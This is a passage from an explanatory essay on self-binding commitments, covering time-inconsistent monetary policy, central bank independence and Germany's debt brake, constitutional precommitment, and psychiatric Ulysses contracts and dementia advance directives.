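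Kydland and Prescott contrast their result with Pollak's work, in which plans fail because successive generations have different preferences. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, says the result does not depend on unforeseen events or on a conflict between the government and its citizens. Stokey's *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (2003) says it holds even if all households are identical.

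Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if each decision is best when the government makes it, given that it will make later decisions in the same way. This is the sophisticated planner's policy, and it can be worse than the best plan. For example, once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less, so few people would apply a consistent policy to patents. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists recommended this kind of policy for inflation.

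### The inflation example

Suppose workers and employers fix wages for the coming year according to the inflation they expect. If prices rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper, firms hire more and output rises. Let *π* be inflation and *π*ᵉ the inflation people expected, and suppose output rises above its normal level by *π* − *π*ᵉ. The government wants to minimise this loss:

*π*² + 0.5 × (*π* − *π*ᵉ − 4)²

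Suppose a government dislikes inflation and would like output to be 4 points above normal. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, explain why a government that shares its citizens' aims might want the extra output. Income tax and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone, so the citizens would welcome it too.

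Once wages are fixed, the loss is smallest when *π* = (*π*ᵉ + 4)/3. If people expect zero inflation, the government will choose 1.33%. But people who understand this won't expect zero. The only forecast that comes true is 2%, because (2 + 4)/3 = 2.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps a promise of zero | 0% | 0% | 0 | 8 |
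| It breaks the promise after people believed it | 0% | 1.33% | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| It chooses freely and people foresee this | 2% | 2% | 0 | 12 |

Economists call free choice at each date "discretion". Here it produces inflation without extra output. A government can't escape this by delivering zero inflation when people expect 2%, because output would fall 2 points below normal and the loss would be 18.

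Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon calculated that in 1981, when the United States owed about $1 trillion, each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. The government raised only about $8 billion that year by creating money.

The example depends heavily on the target of 4. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the American central bank, or Fed), wrote in 1998 that he had never seen central bankers try to push the economy beyond its normal level. With a target of zero, the best choice is *π*ᵉ/3, so people expect no inflation and get none. Even then, the central bank may face a government that wants the extra output.

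### Four remedies

Barro and Gordon asked whether a government's concern for its reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, if the government breaks a promise, people expect the discretionary inflation rate for one period and then trust it again. In the example, a government that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 2.67 this year and loses 4 next year. It will therefore keep the promise if it weights next year at least two thirds as heavily as this year. If it weights next year only half as heavily, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is 0.29%.

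This remedy is fragile. Barro and Gordon note that there are other equilibria with longer or shorter punishments, and nothing in the model determines which one people will settle on. If everyone knows which year is the last, backward induction also eliminates trust in every earlier year, as in Selten's chain-store game.

Other remedies change who sets policy or the incentives they face. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a conservative central banker, who cares less about output than the public does. In 1995 Carl Walsh proposed a contract that penalises the central banker for each point of inflation. Kydland and Prescott preferred fixed rules, simple enough that everyone would notice a departure. They suggested that Congress could legislate such rules with a two-year delay before any change took effect, which would leave little room for surprises.

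To compare these remedies, suppose that after people set wages, an unforeseen event raises or lowers output by 3 points, with equal probability, and the central bank sees the change before acting. The conservative banker gives output a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the contract penalizes its central banker 4 units for each point of inflation.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Output when the event lowers it by 3 | Average loss to the public |
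|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2% | −2 | 15 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0% | −3 | 12.5 |
| Conservative central banker | 0.4% | −2.73 | 11.95 |
| Contract | 0% | −2 | 11 |
| Reputation, if next year counts enough | 0% | −2 | 11 |

The fixed rule prevents the central bank from cushioning bad events. With 5-point events, discretion would be slightly better than the fixed rule. Reputation does as well as the contract only if the public can also see the event, because otherwise people can't tell a justified response from a broken promise.

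The contract does best in the table because the example assumes that someone will enforce it. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that the government has the same reason to waive the penalty as it had to inflate, so the contract only moves the problem. New Zealand came closest to trying such a contract. Its 1989 law required the central bank's governor to agree on an inflation target with the finance minister, and let the minister seek the governor's dismissal if the target was missed.

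### Independence and inflation

Most countries have instead made their central banks more independent of politicians. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the reforms of the 1990s to Kydland and Prescott's work and says they arguably contributed to the low inflation that followed.

In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had found the year before that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, how often the governor was replaced was a better guide to inflation, probably because many governments ignored the law.

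These correlations may not show that independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they secure both an independent central bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they controlled for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan found publication bias in this literature but still detected an effect after correcting for it.

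Newer datasets follow many more countries over time. Ana Carolina Garriga coded central bank laws in 182 countries from 1970 to 2012, and she and Cesar Rodriguez reported in 2020 that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in developing countries too. Davide Romelli's index covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and records 370 reforms. Comparing a country before and after a reform controls for its fixed characteristics, but a country may reform just when its voters turn against inflation, which could itself lower inflation.

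Other researchers measure political pressure directly. Carola Binder found that about a tenth of central banks faced it in an average year, including some with strong legal protection. Thomas Drechsel used records of meetings between American presidents and Fed officials, along with Richard Nixon's well-documented pressure on the Fed chair Arthur Burns. He estimated that pressure to lower interest rates raised prices persistently without raising output, as in the example above. His method relies heavily on the Nixon episode, but it tests the mechanism more directly than comparisons of laws do. Overall, independence probably lowers inflation, but by how much is uncertain.

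### The Federal Reserve's abandoned promise

In 2020 the Fed said that after long periods of inflation below 2%, it would probably aim for inflation moderately above 2% for a time. This "makeup" strategy was meant to help when the Fed's interest rate is near zero and cannot be cut much further. With the rate at zero, borrowing costs −2% after inflation if people expect 2% inflation, and −3% if they expect 3%, so a promise of higher inflation later can stimulate a weak economy now. The promise is hard to keep because once the economy recovers, the central bank would rather go straight back to 2%. It is therefore tempted to allow less inflation than it promised, rather than more.

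The Fed's promise to allow a moderate inflation overshoot never faced a fair test. Fed chair Powell (2025) explained in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that the Fed dropped the strategy because the pandemic recovery brought the highest inflation in 40 years within months of the announcement, which made a deliberate, moderate overshoot irrelevant. The Fed kept its 2% goal. The committee that sets interest rates approved the change unanimously, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee announces approval of updates to its Statement* (2025). The committee can rewrite the statement whenever it likes, so only its reputation binds it.

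That reputation seems to have helped after 2021. The Fed raised its rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, and inflation fell a long way without the large rise in unemployment that had accompanied earlier disinflations. Powell credits stable long-run expectations and the end of pandemic supply problems. This fits the example, in which bringing inflation down to zero is painful only if people expect it to be higher.

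### Who can remove a central banker

Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. No president had tried to fire a governor before.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her case continues. The 5–4 majority ruled narrowly that she had not received proper notice and a chance to respond. It didn't fully define "cause" but held that the threshold must be substantial. Otherwise any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind when they voted. On the same day, the Court ruled that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will (Sherman 2026,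 *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*).

The White House then set up a three-member committee to consider the allegations. Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the process a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing is due on 14 December 2026. So far the Fed has shown little sign of yielding in its decisions. In June 2026 its rate-setting committee, under the new chair Kevin Warsh, voted 12 to 0 against the rate cut Trump had demanded (Kuttner, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*, 2026).

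The Court's opinion also describes how earlier commitments ended. The Continental Congress had printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that it decided it had to "tie its own hands" and gave the power to print it to a bank outside its control. The charters of two later national banks ran out. Congress let the first bank's charter lapse in 1811 and created the second bank five years later. President Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second bank's charter in 1832, and after it ran out the country had no central bank for about 80 years.

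### Germany's debt brake

Governments also try to restrict their own borrowing. Germany wrote a "debt brake" into its constitution in 2009. It limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy) to 0.35% of GDP. Parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency, and did so every year from 2020 to 2023.

For a while, Germany's debt brake continued to limit borrowing despite the strain. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The resulting budget gap helped bring down the governing coalition a year later.

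In March 2025, Germany's parliament amended the debt brake. Defence and some other security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards the limit. A separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects also falls outside it, and the states may now run small deficits. Friedrich Merz, who was about to become chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the brake. An amendment needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and two parties that opposed the package had enough seats in the newly elected parliament to block it, so its supporters passed it in the old parliament, a week before the new one met.

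Part of this looks like a reasonable response to news, since doubts about American protection had grown sharply that winter and a sensible plan would have allowed for that. The infrastructure fund is harder to excuse, because Germany's railways and bridges had been visibly deteriorating for years. The two-thirds requirement made the rule difficult to change, but the politicians who wanted to change it could choose which parliament would vote.

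German public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019. The debt brake may have helped, but so did growth and very low interest rates. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Friedrich Heinemann and colleagues found that fiscal rules are generally associated with smaller deficits, but that the effect is weaker in studies that account for the fact that thrifty countries may be more likely to adopt rules.

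### Constitutions as self-binding

Jon Elster's 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* treated constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did. Kydland and Prescott give an example of such a constitution, which a majority of workers might choose in order to stop themselves from seizing the wealth of capitalists. People who trusted it would save more, and the extra capital would raise the workers' wages.

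Stephen Holmes defended constitutional precommitment in 1988 against the complaint that constitutions let the dead rule the living. He argued that constitutional rules create powers as well as limiting them. A majority cannot decide anything until rules settle who votes and how to count the votes, just as nobody can play chess without its rules. Limits can also strengthen a government, as when a king who cannot repudiate his debts finds it easier to borrow. The argument applies well to electoral rules and property rights, but less well to a ban on a policy that a later majority sincerely favours.

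Jeremy Waldron pressed that point in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). A smoker who hides the cigarettes knows that the later craving is a weakness, but disagreement about free speech or abortion is not a weakness of that kind, since each side may have thought carefully. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on a religious faith after long doubt, locks away her theology books and gives a friend the key. When her doubts return and she asks for the key, it is far from clear that the friend respects her by refusing. Parfit's Russian puts his wife in a position similar to the friend's. Waldron also observes that judges, unlike ropes, must interpret a constitution and often disagree, as they did in the five-to-four vote in Cook's case.

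In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster largely gave up the analogy between constitutions and individual precommitment. He credited the historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that in politics people try to bind others and never themselves. Elster thought this too sweeping, but accepted that constitutions mostly bind others, such as the framers' opponents or later generations. A law that Congress last re-enacted in 1935 protects the Fed's governors from removal without cause, and it now restrains a president who had no part in it. Such a rule may still be good, but its defenders can't appeal to the consent of the person it binds, as Ulysses's crew could.

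Constitutions also bind for less time than the analogy suggests. In a 2009 book, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and found a typical lifespan of about 19 years. Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups took part in making them, and when they were more detailed and easier to amend. If a constitution is too rigid, people who want to change it may replace it instead. By this reasoning, exempting defence spending may have helped the debt brake survive.

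A difficult amendment procedure may not do much to prevent amendments, however. Donald Lutz reported in 1994 that constitutions with harder procedures were amended less often, but Ginsburg and Melton found in 2015 that the formal procedure had little measurable effect. The rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor, which suggests that habits and expectations matter more than the size of the required majority. Germany has amended its constitution more than 60 times since 1949, although every change needs two thirds of both chambers.

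## Clinical trials and legal cases: Ulysses contracts and advance directives

Elster stopped comparing constitutions with Ulysses because constitutions mostly bind other people. A closer match is the Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, used in psychiatry, because patients bind themselves. Someone with bipolar disorder, who has long healthy periods between episodes of mania and depression, may know from experience that when manic they will refuse treatment and spend their savings. While well, they can authorise doctors to treat them during the next manic episode even if they refuse.

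An ordinary advance directive records the wishes of someone who may later be unable to decide, such as a patient in a coma, who will not object to treatment. A self-binding directive is for someone who will be awake and refusing. The signer consents in advance to involuntary admission and treatment, as Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) explain in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*.

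Doctors can treat some patients against their will, but usually only when there is a risk of serious harm. Matthé Scholten, an ethicist at Ruhr University Bochum (2023), points out that social and financial damage often comes earlier, and that patients regret it afterwards. Suppose that, by the standards a person holds when well, an untreated episode does 50 units of harm and a short compulsory admission does 10. If the early signs lead to a full episode 60% of the time, and admission always prevents it, admitting the person at the early signs prevents an average of 30 units of harm and causes 10. If the signs lead to an episode only 10% of the time, admission prevents an average of 5, so it is better to wait.

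### The Dutch scheme

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008 and revised it in 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, and Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe the main steps:

1. A person aged 16 or over who has the capacity to decide writes the directive with the professional treating them. An independent physician assesses their capacity.
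2. The directive describes what should trigger compulsory treatment, what care the person wants and how long it may last. It also names a contact person and gives the document's period of validity.
3. If the trigger occurs and the person refuses care, an independent psychiatrist examines them and the public prosecutor petitions a court.
4. A civil judge decides whether to authorise the treatment.
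5. A person who wants to revoke or change the directive must meet the same conditions as when they wrote it, including the capacity assessment.

The last step makes the directive binding, since someone in a severe episode will probably fail the assessment. But the court procedure is slow. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three countries, reports that authorisation can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic person may have done most of the damage. A mayor can authorise temporary care at once, but only in very urgent situations, which the directive is meant to prevent.

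Few people have signed directives, and clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. In an interview study, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) spoke to seven patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One patient said they never became dangerous enough for doctors to admit them in time without a directive. The policy expert had seen patients stay in voluntary treatment merely because they had a directive. These accounts are useful for understanding how directives work, but the researchers found the patients through professionals who already used directives, so people with bad experiences may be missing.

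Under German law, a treatment refusal in an advance directive holds even if the person is in hospital involuntarily, and the signer can revoke it without formalities. Swiss clinicians may override such a refusal during involuntary commitment. In the Netherlands, a patient can use a directive to authorize doctors to treat them even if they later refuse.

### England and Wales

England and Wales have adopted a weaker rule. The Mental Health Act 2025 defines an "advance choice document" as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment. The person must have capacity when writing it, and it applies only if they later lack capacity on the matter in question. Health bodies must arrange for people to get information about these documents and help writing them. According to NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, clinicians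 must "have regard" to a document and give a reason if they depart from it.

An advance choice document is not a Ulysses contract, because it gives no new power to admit someone before they meet the usual conditions for detention, and clinicians can depart from it.

The provisions on these documents are not yet in force. Parts of the Act came into force on 18 February 2026, but Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the rest. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), a minister promised a public consultation on the accompanying code of practice in early 2027.

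The UK government had also considered letting people consent in advance to admission as voluntary patients. In its 2021 consultation, 68% of individuals supported this, but only 46% of organisations did. The legal scholar Fennell, in *Response to Gov White Paper Mental Health Act 2021*, objected that voluntary patients lack the safeguards that detained patients have. This is a serious problem for any directive that replaces detention with consent, because a patient who objects on the ward would have fewer ways to challenge the decision than a detained patient. The Dutch scheme avoids this problem by requiring a judge, but this causes delay.

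### Trials of crisis plans

Researchers have run several randomised trials of advance planning in psychiatry. Two English trials tested joint crisis plans, in which a patient and the clinical team write down the patient's wishes for a future crisis with the help of an independent facilitator. Claire Henderson and colleagues published the first in 2004. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) designed a larger trial, CRIMSON, to test whether its promising result would hold up, and reported the outcome in 2013. In France, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, offered patients help with advance directives from peer workers, who have experienced mental illness and psychiatric care themselves.

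| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Compulsory admission or treatment, with the offer of a plan | With usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 15 months | 13% | 27% |
| CRIMSON | 569 | 18 months | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 12 months | 27% | 40% |

Tinland and colleagues also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five earlier trials, which found that advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by about 25%.

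The English trials may have had different results because clinicians were more involved in the first. *Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that the first trial's facilitator was a senior nurse whom most of the local teams knew, and that most clinicians took part in the planning. CRIMSON's facilitators were less senior and unknown to the teams, and many clinicians did not engage. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact, and striking results from small trials often shrink in repeat trials.

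The participants differed too. Everyone in the French trial had had a compulsory admission in the previous year, whereas CRIMSON required only a psychiatric admission of any kind in the previous two years, so there were fewer compulsory admissions to prevent. The results also conflict less than they first appear to, because a moderate benefit is consistent with both. CRIMSON's estimated odds ratio was 0.90 (95% interval 0.58 to 1.39), and the French trial's was 0.58 (0.37 to 0.92).

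The French figures suggest that the written document explains only part of the difference in compulsory admissions. Just over half of the patients who were offered help completed a directive, and clinicians followed one in a crisis for only 22 patients. Yet 26 fewer patients in this group than in the control group had a compulsory admission. Almost as many were admitted to hospital (70 against 79), but 17 of the 70 had only voluntary admissions, while all 79 admitted control patients had at least one compulsory admission. Talking to a peer worker may have made patients readier to accept help. The treating clinicians also knew which group each patient was in, which could have influenced their decisions.

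None of these plans required anyone to treat a patient who later refused. French psychiatric directives had no formal legal framework, and English clinicians could depart from a joint crisis plan. The trials therefore support joint planning but provide little evidence about binding. They also measured success by a fall in compulsory admissions, which is the wrong test for a Ulysses contract because a directive that worked as its signer intended might cause an extra compulsory admission and save the signer's job. A trial of binding directives would need to measure debts, lost relationships and the signer's own judgment after recovery.

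### What people with bipolar disorder say

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that some of them had designed and that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents with the disorder, 77% thought it a good idea to have their plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 of these respondents, of whom 82% were in favour. Of those in favour, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. Of the 65 who were against, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid.

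A third of the 565 respondents had experienced involuntary detention. The share was higher among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%), so support was not concentrated among people without that experience.

The survey probably overstates this support. The charity wrote to about 20,000 people, and fewer than 6% completed a questionnaire. The question began with the remark that some people thought the statement was a good idea. It did not mention detention or force, so someone could agree while thinking of a plan to refuse a particular drug. The survey shows that many people with bipolar disorder want something like a Ulysses contract, but not how many would sign one.

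### Margo and her earlier self

Unlike people with bipolar disorder, who usually recover from an episode, people with advanced dementia cannot later say whether the override was right, so the authority of their earlier wishes is much harder to settle.

In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted, listened to music and ate peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed her in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that Margo, before her illness, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

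Dworkin thought that doctors should withhold the antibiotics. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, but she once had one, and Dworkin thought it still determined what was good for her. He also held that respecting autonomy means letting people shape their lives by their own values, so the decision Margo made while competent should still apply after she lost the capacity to make such decisions.

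The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests should come first. People who sign such documents often know little about dementia, and cannot revise their decision once they have learned what it is like. Many people do not care much about giving their lives an overall shape. If the document is followed, the woman who dies will be the present Margo, who eats her sandwiches and cannot recognise any stake of her own in it. Dresser added that if dementia breaks enough psychological connections, the signer may not even be the same person, which is also Parfit's worry about the Russian.

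In 1999 Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not merely want them, long after they have lost the ability to plan. On her view their current values deserve respect, so the earlier self's authority begins later in the disease than Dworkin supposed.

Dworkin is right that people have interests in what happens after they stop caring about it, as anyone who makes a will assumes. But following Margo's directive would deprive her of the rest of a life she enjoys, so it needs a much stronger justification than carrying out a will, which deprives the dead of nothing. Dresser's argument is less persuasive when the patient is miserable, because then earlier wishes and present interests may favor the same decision.

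### Advance requests for euthanasia

Dutch law has allowed written advance requests for euthanasia since 2002. The doctor must still be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable and without prospect of improvement, and an independent physician must assess the case.

In 2016 a doctor in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She had asked in writing for euthanasia if she had to enter a nursing home, but her wording also suggested that she would choose the moment herself. In the nursing home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she moved during the procedure. Prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court acquitted her in 2019.

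On 21 April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request from someone whose dementia has left them unable to express their will, if the request covers that situation and the other legal conditions are met. The doctor can consider what the person meant and need not follow the wording literally, but must watch for behaviour or remarks suggesting that the patient's condition is not the one they had in mind. The review committees later changed their guidance to accept sedation before euthanasia when a doctor expects the patient to become agitated.

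The ruling gives the earlier self less authority than Dworkin would, because it requires the patient to be suffering now as well as to have made a written request. A contented Margo would not qualify. But the ruling still lets a doctor go ahead without asking the patient, which Dresser would find hardest to accept.

Such cases remain rare. Nearly all Dutch euthanasia for dementia takes place at an early stage, while the patient can still confirm the request. Some people die sooner than they would like because they doubt that anyone will carry out the request later. They lose out as sophisticated planners do, like the viewer who skips the first episode for fear of watching the second. A reliable advance request would give them the extra months, but they would be asking a doctor to end the life of someone who may no longer want to die.

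Quebec has accepted advance requests for assisted death since 30 October 2024. Someone with a serious and incurable illness that will take away their capacity to consent can describe the signs that should lead to it. When those signs appear, professionals must also find that the person seems to be suffering unbearably. They must respect any refusal the person then expresses, so the scheme is not a Ulysses contract, which would hold the person to the earlier request.

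Quebec went ahead although Canada's federal Criminal Code made no exception for such requests. The province's prosecution service told its prosecutors not to charge professionals who follow the provincial law. Unless the federal parliament amends the Code, people who sign a request rely on that instruction staying in place, perhaps for many years.

### When an override is justified

We can distinguish a justified override from one self coercing another by asking whether the person has lost capacity, whether they have been through the same thing before, and whether they can approve of the override afterwards.

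| Case | Has the person lost capacity? | Have they been through it before? | Can they endorse the override later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mania | Usually | Yes, if it has recurred | Yes |
| The first signs of mania | Often not | Yes, if it has recurred | Yes |
| Advanced dementia | Yes | No | No |
| Parfit's Russian | No | No | Only if his ideals return |

Capacity is the most important legal consideration, but relying on it leaves a gap where a directive would be most useful. Doctors can often treat someone who has clearly lost capacity even without a directive, while enforcing one against someone who still has capacity overrides a competent refusal. Gergel and colleagues call this the main concern about self-binding directives. A directive can narrow the gap by describing how the person's judgement starts to fail, which gives an assessor a better guide than a general checklist. The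 UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the whole approach and wants to abolish involuntary treatment, but a ban would also prevent people from choosing such treatment for themselves.

Someone who has had four manic episodes knows what they say during them and what they think of it afterwards. Neither Margo nor the young Russian could have this kind of knowledge, which comes from repeated episodes. This is a good reason to treat the directive as authoritative even when the signer's capacity is in doubt, and to be wary of directives signed after a single episode.

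Later endorsement is the most direct evidence, but doctors do not have it when they act and cannot assume it will follow. In a 2009 English study by Stefan Priebe and colleagues, only 40% of the patients interviewed a year after an involuntary admission thought it had been justified. Those patients had not asked for admission in advance, so people who sign Ulysses contracts might well be more approving. Treatment could also produce the approval, though that is less of a worry when the patient already approved of such treatment before the episode.

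Because episodes recur, the signer can also correct the directive. Patients and clinicians in the Dutch interviews wanted a review after each use of compulsory care, and complained that it often didn't happen. A review would let someone who regretted the admission change the trigger or revoke the directive before the next episode.
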